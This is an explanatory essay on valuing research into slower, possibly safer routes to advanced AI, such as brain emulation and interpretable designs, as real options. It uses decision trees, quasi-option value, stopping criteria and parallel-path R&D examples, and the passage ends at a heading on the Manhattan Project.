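# Valuing slower but possibly safer paths to advanced AI as options

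## What does it mean to fund a second path to AI as an option?

Most of the money spent on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pays for a single method, training large neural networks on data. Some researchers have proposed also funding methods that would probably take longer but might be safer. The two main candidates are copying the workings of a human brain in software and designing systems whose reasoning people can read. Early funding would keep a substitute within reach in case the main method proves too dangerous or stops improving, but it would not commit anybody to finishing either one. Economists call this kind of purchase an option, meaning a right to do something later without an obligation to do it.

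### The leading path and the slower paths

The leading path is the way developers build most advanced AI today, which is by training neural networks. A neural network is a program built around a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the network further by rewarding it for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer. Much of the improvement in these systems has come from scale, meaning more data, larger networks and more computing power ("compute"). Engineers choose the design and the data, but they do not write the rules by which the finished network reaches its answers.

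A slower path is another route to comparable ability that people expect to take longer and that may be safer. The best-known example is whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. Then they preserve the brain, slice it, image the slices and trace the connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Finally, they build a computer model that fits both the map and the recordings. An emulation has to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the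 diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Partial brain emulation is less ambitious and reproduces some of the brain's mechanisms without a whole mind.

An interpretable architecture is an AI design built so that people can see how it reaches its outputs. For example, a simple scoring rule for loans might add points for income and subtract points for missed payments, so anyone can follow the sum and see why an application failed. More ambitious designs keep an explicit model of the world that engineers can inspect, or pass each decision through a layer of concepts that the designers named in advance. Many researchers also study ordinary neural networks after training to work out what the numbers inside them do, which may make the leading path safer but does not create a second one.

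### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The case for a second path grew out of differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that even if a technology is banned, somebody will probably develop it if it has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal with a destructive machine that copies itself. Bostrom therefore concluded that policy should influence how fast technologies develop and, where possible, in what order, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, come before biological weapons.

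The same passage lists superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could help against other dangers such as hostile nanotechnology. Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, except that it might be important to reach it through "uploading", an older word for emulating a person's brain, and nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. This brief remark already contains the idea that the route to advanced AI could matter as well as the date.

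Bostrom returned to the principle in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), partly to answer people who think it futile to steer technology. *Differential technological development*, a compilation of writings on the subject, reprints the main passages. Bostrom proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if that is true, funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, all of which still matter. The principle also became narrower. As worded in KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, it is aimed especially at technologies that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

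Funding a second path is different from slowing all research. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and its remedy is fifteen. If all research stops for five years, the danger arrives in fifteen years and the remedy in twenty, so the world is still exposed for five years. If all research runs at half speed, the exposed period doubles to ten years. Bringing the remedy forward by six years eliminates the exposed period, because the remedy then arrives a year before the danger.

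Speeding up one technology also takes less monitoring and agreement than holding another back. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring infrastructure as halting it, and that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. A grant for brain research needs no such monitoring. Anders Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that one willing funder can start a protective project even if all the others wrongly turn it down, whereas restraint needs everybody to agree. But a grant does not by itself delay the leading path.

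Sandberg sorts protective technologies by how they act. Some modify the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a power plant, some defend against its effects, and others are substitutes that deliver the same benefits with less risk. A slower path to AI would be a substitute. Sandberg's example of a successful substitute is solar power, which began expensive, but its backers persisted and the price of a module fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to a slower path to AI. Each solar panel can displace a little coal, but running a brain emulation alongside a dangerous AI system doesn't reduce the danger unless someone switches the other system off. Sandberg also notes that the first technology to arrive tends to attract the investment, set the standards and gain the users. This can end in lock-in, where a head start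 makes switching to a rival unattractive even if the rival would have been better.

It is also hard to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which may make its owner more willing to strike first because it stops incoming missiles. Bostrom counted work on superintelligence as protective in 2002, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now. Calling a slower path "safer" is also a forecast, and that forecast is disputed for brain emulation.

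### Options, insurance and hedges

A family wants to buy a house but is still waiting to hear about a job in the town. For $2,000, the seller agrees to hold the house for three months at a price of $300,000. The family now has an option, and the $2,000 is its premium. If the job comes through, they can exercise the option by paying the $300,000 and taking the house. Otherwise, they can choose not to buy and lose only the premium. The option expires after three months, so a job offer in the fourth month would come too late. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston similarly explains that the holder of an option on shares never has to exercise it at a loss, and that before expiry part of the option's value comes from the chance that circumstances will change.

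Outside financial markets, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later investment, obtained by spending a smaller sum now. *Real Options Analysis*, a critical review of the field, credits Stewart Myers with coining the term in 1977 for investments that involve learning and flexibility, such as research carried out in stages. For a slower path to AI, the smaller sum, or premium, pays for early research, trained people and instruments. Exercising the option means paying for full development and then relying on the result. The option expires when it becomes worthless, for instance because the leading path has already produced systems that nobody can undo. A parallel-path strategy is broader, in that a funder develops several approaches to one goal at once and chooses among them as evidence arrives.

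The research option is less well defined than the option on the house. The seller of the house has signed a contract, but nobody is obliged to provide the funder with a working brain emulation at any price. The exercise price and expiry date are also unknown. The family can exercise its option in an afternoon, while fully developing a slower path would take years, so the funder has to decide to exercise years before the option expires.

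People who favour a second path often call it insurance or a hedge rather than an option. An insurance policy pays out when a specified loss occurs. A hedge gains value when something else the holder depends on loses value. FutureLearn's *Hedging and insurance* treats insurance as one form of hedging and points out that a hedge softens the consequences of a bad event but does not prevent it. These categories also overlap with options. The San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) describes the American government's guarantee of bank deposits as a put option, which is a right to sell at a fixed price. When a bank's assets fall below the value of its deposits, the bank in effect sells those assets to the insurer.

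A research programme on a slower path is like an option because the funder can stop, continue or expand it as results come in. It is also like insurance because the funder pays for protection they would be content never to need. However, insurance pays out after a loss, and no payment helps after an irreversible disaster, so the slower path has to be in use before the disaster occurs. The programme is a hedge to the extent that its value rises when the leading path does worse than expected, and it is a poor hedge if the same cause could hold back both paths.

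### Cover against danger and cover against a stall

Advocates of brain emulation have had two different problems in mind. The older concern is that the leading path to AI will work but produce systems too unsafe to rely on. By 2010, people were raising this concern in online discussions of AI risk. They argued that reasonably sane human minds already exist, so copying some of them might be easier than inventing a machine with good values. If a few members of a large uploaded group turned out badly, the rest could restrain them. Critics replied that designed AI would arrive first anyway, and that the neuroscience needed for emulation might speed up its development.

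Anna Salamon made the argument more definite in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk presenting joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Salamon did not regard emulation as a stable end point, because emulated researchers could design AI. Its value was the extra time it could provide to design AI carefully. If one side in an arms race reached emulation first with a four-year lead, and its emulated researchers ran at a thousand times human speed, that lead would become four thousand years of working time. Salamon was least sure about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

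*Superintelligence* discusses the same proposal with less enthusiasm. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but that a second transition, from emulations to designed AI, might follow and bring its own risks. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about controlling designed AI and expects the two technologies to arrive at about the same time. The timing condition makes sense because extra funding is more likely to change which technology arrives first when the two are close together.

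The newer argument is that progress on the leading path may stall. Randal Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, builds on a forecast by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, would grow by about five factors of ten in four years and by more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, delivered at most one and a half per decade. Much of the forecast growth comes from gains that cannot recur. Chips become specialised for AI only once, and spending on a single computing cluster can hardly exceed $100 billion to $1 trillion. After that, on Aschenbrenner's account, spending can grow only with the economy, at about 2 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase would take more than a century. Koene argues that if AGI has not arrived by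 then, further scaling would probably cost more than hiring human researchers, and progress would depend on new ideas, which may have to come from studying the brain. At the end of 2026 the leading path is still advancing quickly, so the stall that this hedge covers has not occurred.

The leading path could stall or prove dangerous, and a programme can be good value as insurance against one of these events but poor value against the other. After a stall, developers would turn to an alternative for their own commercial reasons, there would be time to build it, and it would be useful even if it were no safer than what it replaced. If the leading path proved dangerous, it would still be working and probably profitable, so somebody would have to hold it back or persuade its owners to switch. In that case, a substitute would be worth nothing if it arrived late and very little if it were no safer.

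The two arguments also differ on spillover, which is knowledge from work on one path that speeds up another, including a dangerous one. Koene counts the transfer of algorithms from the brain into AI as a benefit. For a funder worried about danger, it may be the main way that paying the premium does harm. Salamon names three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and observes that all of them also speed up brain-like AI. Emulation is also incomplete insurance against a stall in AI, because if AI slows when hardware stops improving, emulation may slow too.

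### What a funder would need to estimate

Anyone judging a second path must do so under deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to the decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that should produce them. Funders have no record of earlier transitions to advanced AI from which to estimate probabilities, as a fire insurer can from past fires, so they need other methods.

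Whatever the method, the answer turns on five quantities:

- the cost, which includes the premium now, the much larger bill for full development if the funder exercises the option, and any harm from spillover;
- the chance that the slower path is ready before expiry;
- the chance that anyone needs it, with separate estimates for danger and for a stall;
- the chance that developers and governments would actually use it if it were ready and they needed it;
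- the gain in safety from using it, compared with what the leading path would offer by then. For a funder concerned only with a stall, the corresponding quantity is the gain in ability.

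## How is a research path valued as an option?

Businesses usually evaluate a project by calculating its net present value, which is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later sums counted for less than present ones. An analyst recommends the project if the result is positive. This suits a project that the owner will finish whatever happens, but the funder of research on a slower path to AI can stop partway. Most of the money would go to full development, and by then the funder would know from early studies whether the path works and would know more about how dangerous the leading path is. Including the cost of full development in every case therefore overstates the project's expected cost.

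### A two-stage decision tree

The following example uses invented numbers. A funder can pay 1 for a study of a slower path. The study has a 0.2 probability of showing that the path is viable, and the leading path has a 0.3 probability of proving unsafe. Assuming these events are independent, the probability of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, though in practice a common cause could affect both. Full development of the slower path costs 20. A working substitute is worth 500 if the leading path is unsafe and nothing otherwise. For simplicity, later money counts as much as present money.

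A decision tree lays out choices and events in order. Here the funder decides whether to pay for the study, then learns whether the slower path is viable and whether the leading path is unsafe, and finally decides whether to pay for full development. The analyst solves the tree backwards from the last choice. The funder should pay the 20 for full development only if the slower path is viable and the leading path is unsafe, in which case the gain is 480. Both conditions hold 6 per cent of the time, so the option to develop the slower path is worth 28.8 on average, or 27.8 after subtracting the cost of the study.

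Suppose instead that the funder commits to full development at the start. The cost is 21 in every case and the expected benefit is 0.06 × 500 = 30, so the plan is worth 9. Studying first is worth 18.8 more because it saves the development cost of 20 in the other 94 per cent of cases. This difference can change the decision. If a working substitute were worth 300 instead of 500, committing at once would lose 3 on average, and a funder using a conventional calculation would reject the project, but studying first would still be worth 15.8.

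So far the example assumes that a viable substitute would always be ready in time and that people would always switch to it. If both happen only one time in ten, most of the value disappears. If the chance of viability also falls to 0.02, the study is no longer worth its price.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Study first, develop only if viable and needed | 0.06 × (500 − 20) − 1 | 27.8 |
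| Commit to full development at once | 0.06 × 500 − 21 | 9 |
| Study first, substitute ready and adopted one time in ten | 0.006 × (500 − 20) − 1 | 1.88 |
| The same, with viability at 0.02 | 0.0006 × (500 − 20) − 1 | −0.71 |

Even the 1.88 is slightly high, because it assumes that the funder, before paying the 20, learns whether the substitute would be ready and adopted. If the funder learns this only afterwards, the option is worth 0.8.

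The ordinary net present value calculation is correct when a company faces no uncertainty, as Brandão, Dyer and Fernandes point out in *The Valuation of R&D Projects with on Option to Expand*. Such a company learns nothing along the way, so its first decision stays right. The calculation is also correct if news arrives but could not change what the funder does. Copeland and Antikarov, two advocates of real options quoted in *Real Options Analysis*, therefore go too far when they write that net present value "systematically undervalues every investment opportunity".

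### When uncertainty adds value

An option can become more valuable as its outcome becomes less certain. Suppose the funder has reached the last choice, development still costs 20, and the substitute is certain to be worth 30. The right to develop it is worth 10. Suppose instead that the substitute is equally likely to be worth 0 or 60, and the funder finds out which before paying. The average is still 30, but the right is now worth 20, because the funder has a half chance of gaining 40 and otherwise doesn't develop the substitute and avoids the cost.

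*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a general version of this for companies adopting AI. In its model, a company can deploy current AI fully, run a small pilot, or wait. If future AI progress becomes harder to predict while the average forecast stays the same, waiting and piloting become at least as valuable as before, and usually more valuable. The value of deploying immediately does not change, because a company that has already committed takes the bad outcomes along with the good.

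Uncertainty alone doesn't make a speculative research programme valuable. Extra uncertainty adds nothing to the value of the option if it could not change the decision. If the substitute is equally likely to be worth 25 or 35, for example, the funder pays the 20 either way and the right is still worth 10. Extra uncertainty also adds nothing if the funder has to pay before finding out. Many doubts about a slower path lower the average outcome instead of spreading outcomes around it. Doubt about whether developers would adopt a substitute, for instance, reduced the value in the decision tree from 27.8 to 1.88.

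Uncertainty about the expiry date can raise or lower an option's value. Suppose a slower path needs twenty years. If the option is certain to expire in fifteen, it is worthless. If it is equally likely to expire in five years or twenty-five, the average is still fifteen, but the path now has a 50% chance of being ready in time. The same uncertainty would lower the value of a path that needs ten years, because that path would otherwise be certain to be ready in time. So a funder who thinks a path will probably be too late may still have a reason to support it, provided there is a real chance that the leading path takes much longer than expected.

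### Options on further options

Most research has more than two stages. Paying for each stage buys the right to pay for the next, and economists call the whole sequence a compound option. A funder of brain emulation might ask for a working model of a small animal's brain before paying for work on a larger one.

The tree can also include several stages. Suppose the study is split into a pilot that costs 0.2 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and a main study that costs 0.8 and succeeds half the time. The total cost and overall chance of success stay the same. After a successful pilot, the right to run the main study is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 480 − 0.8 = 71.2. The pilot has a 40 per cent chance of success, so the whole programme is worth 0.4 × 71.2 − 0.2 = 28.28. This is 0.48 more than before, because the funder avoids paying for the main study if the pilot fails. The gain would be larger if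 the later stage were more expensive. But a long series of risky stages is unlikely to succeed. With five stages that each succeed half the time, the chance of finishing is only 3 per cent.

Brandão and colleagues deal with the unknown exercise price by modelling a company that starts with an estimate of the cost to completion and revises it as the work proceeds. An overrun in one stage raises the expected cost of the next, so early overruns suggest that the whole programme will cost more. The company can stop at any time, whereas an earlier model they discuss let it stop only between stages, so it could end up paying for work it already knew was hopeless. Brandão and colleagues also include a constant risk that a rival's breakthrough suddenly makes the project worthless. An advance on the leading path to AI could do the same to a slower path, although that risk would probably grow over time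 rather than stay constant.

### Waiting and investing to learn

Staging saves money by postponing the largest payment. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated the ability to postpone as an option itself. An investor who makes an irreversible investment today gives up the chance to learn more before committing. Environmental economists had developed a related idea twenty years earlier. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They identified quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

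People often confuse quasi-option value with the Dixit–Pindyck option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much an investor gains from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never.

In the example, if the study has succeeded, starting full development immediately is worth 0.3 × 500 − 20 = 130. Waiting to learn whether the leading path is unsafe is worth 0.3 × 480 = 144, because the funder saves the 20 in the 70 per cent of cases where the leading path turns out to be safe. But waiting may also make the substitute late.

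| Chance that waiting makes the substitute late | Start now | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 144 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 per cent | 130 | 136.5 | 14 | 6.5 |
| 10 per cent | 130 | 129 | 14 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is 14 in every row, but in the last row the funder should start at once. The net benefit of waiting can be negative even though quasi-option value never is. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic, A. M. Freeman, and add that Arrow and Fisher never said irreversible actions are always wrong. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis and is not a separate benefit to add at the end. A funder who has already solved the tree would count the value of flexibility twice by adding a bonus for it to the 27.8.

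The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone acts from information that only acting can produce. Botanists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains enough oil. If acting is the only way to learn, the case for at least some action is stronger, and it then matters a lot how much action is needed.

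A slower path to AI involves both kinds of information. We will learn more about the dangers of the leading path whether or not anyone funds brain emulation, which is a reason to delay expensive work on emulation. But only research can show whether emulation works, which is a reason to spend early. The usual compromise is to pay for the cheap study now and hold the 20 in reserve.

Even the cheap study is worth doing now only if time matters. With no deadline, the funder in the example should wait until the leading path proves unsafe and only then pay for the study, a plan worth 0.3 × (0.2 × 480 − 1) = 28.5 instead of 27.8. That small advantage disappears if the delay adds more than about a 2 per cent chance of being late. Starting full development early is justified only if waiting adds a chance of just over 9 per cent. If the only convincing test of the slower path used 10 of the 20 that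 full development costs, the funder should wait for news of danger unless the delay added a chance of about 23 per cent. An early study is therefore much easier to justify for a path that researchers can test cheaply.

Tewari reaches a similar conclusion about companies. However uncertain the future is, a pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. A company that waits sees better AI arrive but does not learn how to use it. Similarly, an unfunded field does not train the people it would later need in a hurry. Tewari's model leaves out competition between companies, so it cannot show how a race would change the timing.

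The developers of the leading path could also argue that they need to act to learn, since some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. Fisher and Hanemann's question about how much action is necessary applies here too. If a contained experiment would reveal the danger, the need for information does not justify releasing the system widely.

### Why the Black–Scholes formula does not carry over

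Traders often value financial options with the Black–Scholes formula, which uses the asset's current price, the exercise price, the time to expiry, the interest rate and the asset's volatility (how much its price varies). The formula works because a trader can reproduce the payoff of an option on shares by holding some of the shares, borrowing money and adjusting both as the price moves. The option must then cost the same as this copy, because otherwise somebody could make a risk-free profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. The formula therefore doesn't require an estimate of the chance that the share price will rise.

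Shares in a future brain emulation don't exist, so an analyst has no price or volatility to put into the formula, and a trader has nothing to build the copy from. *Real Options Analysis* quotes Dixit and Pindyck, who give a research venture with unpredictable results as an example where such a copy may not exist. The formula also assumes that prices move in small random steps, but a single experiment can end a research programme.

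The choice of method greatly affects an option's estimated value, even when market prices offer some help. *Real Options Analysis* works through an invented case in which a company can pay $20 million for the right to buy a gas field for $175 million in two years. An estimate based on the share price of a similar gas company valued the right at $19 million, slightly less than its price. A decision tree based on the company's own estimates valued it at $280 million after subtracting the price. The paper compares five methods. Buying the right was the best choice under two of them, buying the field at once was best under another two, and buying neither was best under the fifth. Much of the disagreement came from the inputs, such as how much gas the field was assumed to contain.

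One of the five methods, developed by James Smith and Robert Nau, uses market prices for risks that people can trade, such as changes in the price of gas, and expert judgement for the rest. Almost none of the important risks of a slower path to AI can be traded, so a funder who follows this method has to rely on a decision tree and estimated probabilities.

Valuing the path is also difficult because everyone would share the loss from unsafe AI. Brandão and colleagues make no special allowance for a project's technical risks, because shareholders who own parts of many companies can expect good and bad luck to cancel out. But nobody can escape a worldwide disaster by spreading their investments. Protection against such a loss is therefore worth more than its average payoff, just as a family may sensibly buy fire insurance that costs more than the average claim. The figure of 500 would have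 to include this extra value, which cannot be inferred from any market price. The funder would not receive the 500 either. If a company could capture only a hundredth of the benefit, it would gain 5 and would never pay 20 for full development, even if it knew that the world needed the substitute.

### The objection that research rarely stops on time

All these calculations assume that the funder will stop when it should. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that organisations can do this with open-ended research. They argue that paying in instalments does not by itself create an option, because the flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project. To do that, an organisation needs to settle in advance what the project is for, what would count as failure and when to decide. Most of this is already settled for a share option, because the market shows what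 the shares are worth, the holder cannot change their value, and the contract has an expiry date. A research team, however, is trying to improve the project it reports on, can change its aims along the way, and often has no outside deadline.

Adner and Levinthal call the central problem the "impossibility of proving failure". A missed milestone shows only that a team did not succeed with a certain amount of time and money, not that it would fail with more, or with a different method, or in a different market. The people closest to the project also have the most to lose if it closes. An executive with twenty projects is "holding the option", but the manager of one of them is "being the option". Staff at one technology company that Adner and Levinthal spoke to used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally agreed to end but that kept surviving.

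Funders need to be strictest about stopping when the research is a long shot. In the optimistic version of the example, a funder who never stops still gets 9, down from 27.8. The pessimistic version is worth only 1.88, and its value falls below zero if the funder goes on to pay the 20 in just one in ten of the cases where doing so is pointless.

Stopping is hard even for a funder who ignores past spending, as economists recommend. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation", in which sunk costs make it reasonable to continue. If a funder has already spent 15 of the 20, finishing costs only 5 more and is worthwhile if the chance of gaining 500 is above 1 per cent. Starting would have required a chance above 4 per cent. A programme can therefore rationally continue on prospects too poor to have justified starting it.

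In one of several replies in the same journal issue, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that criteria fixed at the start rest on what people knew then, and the purpose of research is to learn. They add that abandonment is only one form of flexibility, since an organisation can also change a project's size or direction. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives its owner better access to them than others have. They list other ways to end failing projects, including public spending limits, regular reviews and giving the decision to people who did not start the project. In one of their examples, a team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology, but after advice from McGrath it first tested its assumptions in small markets. The company later closed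 the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, are also more hopeful. They suggest that organisations develop rules of thumb to counter their biases, because ignoring option-like investments would put them at a disadvantage. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that organisations are likely to keep funding failing projects mainly outside the setting of unregulated, profit-seeking companies. A slower path would still face this risk, because governments and charities are among its most likely funders.

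In a rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal reply that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a problem of good management. An organisation that closes projects efficiently will sometimes discard an unexpected discovery, but pursuing every discovery makes it hard to close any project. Later evidence partly supports the options approach. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that companies that invested in sequence had higher sales of new products, but that neither small initial commitments nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect on its own. However, sales are a poor guide to the value of research meant for an emergency.

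For a slower path to AI, Adner and Levinthal have the stronger argument about changes of direction. A company doesn't mind if a failed product turns into a different successful one. But suppose an emulation programme falls behind and its researchers find that their results improve ordinary neural networks. The programme now looks like a success, and it may attract more money because of a spillover that its funder wanted to avoid. McGrath and colleagues are right that a funder should learn from the research, but the funder also has to check that the programme still serves its original purpose.

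### Criteria for stopping an AI research path

In the example, full development is worth starting after the study only if there is more than a 4 per cent chance (20 divided by 500) that the substitute works, that it arrives in time, and that people need it and switch to it. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so a funder would have to write down evidence that stands in for it.

Some of that evidence is technical. For brain emulation, a funder could require a model of a small animal's brain to predict recordings that the researchers had withheld, and could set the required accuracy, the deadline and the maximum cost per neuron. For an interpretable architecture, the funder could require the system to reach a stated share of the leading path's score on a fixed set of tasks, and require outsiders who read its reasoning to predict its mistakes. Work that narrowly misses such a target could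 get one extension of fixed length, so that the team can't keep postponing the deadline.

Other reasons to stop are unrelated to technical progress. The programme should end if its earliest credible completion date falls after the option is expected to expire. The funder should choose in advance which forecast it will use to judge this, and update that forecast at least once a year. The programme should also end if the substitute turns out to have the same dangers as the leading path, or if the leading path becomes safe enough not to need a replacement. If developers of the leading path begin to build on the programme's results, the funder should restrict publication or stop the work. A team that finds a good medical use for its methods can apply for medical funding.

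Knowledge will change, so the criteria should be open to revision, but only at scheduled reviews and by people whose jobs do not depend on the programme. The reviewers should record any change before the next results arrive, so that nobody can change a target to fit disappointing results. Stopping too early is also a mistake. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* cites earlier warnings that managers without a market price to guide them may exercise options wrongly or drop ones that would have given them an advantage.

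The funder also needs to decide in advance what evidence of danger, short of proof, would justify going ahead, because full development has to begin years before the option expires. A charity that can afford the study may be unable to afford full development. If so, it should find out before the study begins whether a government or a company would take over the funding.

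## When is it better to develop several approaches at once?

The calculations so far concern a funder who studies one slower path to AI, but a funder can also start several at once, which is called a parallel-path strategy. Much of the theory comes from American weapons research in the 1950s, when the US Air Force tended to specify a whole system before development began. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought this was a mistake. They argued that first estimates of a design's cost and performance were too unreliable to justify choosing one design at the start, as Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*.

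Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, contrasted this with a sequential strategy, in which a manager backs the approach that looks best and tries another only if it fails. Their definition of a parallel strategy requires that success by any one approach would be enough, which is reasonable for a fighter aircraft but problematic for AI.

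### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) re-examines a numerical example from a 1961 article by Nelson, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design. A good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force finishes one design, and chooses a poor one only if no prototype reveals a good one.

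With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the Air Force is less likely to have to finish a poor design.

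| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

A third prototype saves only $7.2 million in development costs, which is less than its price. But it also saves about four months, so three prototypes are best if the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved. A fourth saves too little money and time to be worthwhile.

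The last row of the table is Scherer's correction to Nelson, who compared parallel plans only with a single prototype. The Air Force could also build one prototype, start a second only if the first design is poor, and start a third only if the second is poor too. This costs $80.4 million, less than any parallel plan, because the Air Force usually finds a good design before it has paid for all three prototypes. It also takes 65.7 months, longer than any other plan. At Nelson's price for delay, the time saved by parallel work is worth the extra money, but if a month is worth less than about half a million dollars, trying the designs one after another is better than any parallel plan.

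Scherer also objects to assuming a fixed loss per unit of delay. A funder who finishes late loses the benefit that the finished product would have provided in the meantime. For a substitute for dangerous AI, a year's delay might lose little of the substitute's benefit if it is still ready before the option expires, but would lose nearly all of it if it is not.

### How many approaches are worth funding?

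Suppose a success is worth 500, a second success adds nothing, and each approach costs 20 to try and has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. If a funder already supports *n* approaches, adding another helps only if it succeeds and all the others fail. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the extra approach is worth funding if 500 × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ is more than 20.

| Chance that each approach succeeds | Best number if success is worth 500 | Best number if success is worth 1,000 |
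|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 | 5 |
| 20 per cent | 8 | 11 |
| 5 per cent | 5 | 18 |
| 3 per cent | 0 | 14 |

Scherer concludes that, in general, more approaches are worth funding when success is more valuable and when each approach is less likely to succeed. The table supports the conclusion about value, but the one about probability holds only up to a point, because an approach with a very small chance of success may not be worth trying at all. In Scherer's simulations, approaches with a 1 per cent chance of success made no profit unless the prize was large enough. Scherer also found that the best number of approaches depends more heavily on the size of the prize when success is unlikely. At a 3 per cent chance of success, doubling the prize raises the best number from zero to fourteen. Two people whose estimates of the value of safer AI differ by a factor of two could therefore disagree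 about whether to fund unlikely approaches at all.

A funder can also combine the two strategies by trying several approaches at once and starting more only if they all fail. Scherer simulated experiments that cost $1,000 each and had a 1 per cent chance of success, where success led to benefits of $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the experiments had to take place in one year, running 108 was most profitable and gave a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. With two annual rounds, the best plan allowed for up to 174 experiments and raised that chance to 83 per cent. The expected time rose from 1 year to 1.42 years, but profits were substantially higher because success in the first round made the second unnecessary. Third and fourth rounds added little.

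This result does not depend on learning, since Scherer assumed that failed attempts do not improve later ones. If they do, there is a stronger case for working in sequence. Parallel work is more attractive if the teams can help each other, or if several successes would each be useful.

Successes may also differ greatly in value. Scherer simulated throwing darts at a board with 100 hidden payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Across 40 such boards, the best payoff ranged from about $58,000 to more than $1 million. The thrower could not aim, and hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, the most profitable number of throws was at least 100, the most that Scherer tried. At $4,000 a throw, a thrower with perfect aim would have needed only 29. At $8,000 a throw, the best number was about 20. A few lucky hits strongly affected these figures,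 so the exact numbers mean little, but it is clearly worth testing many approaches when tests are cheap and nobody can tell in advance which approach will be outstanding. Slower paths to AI may also differ greatly in how much safety they offer, which is a reason to test several kinds of design cheaply before spending heavily on one.

### The Manhattan Project

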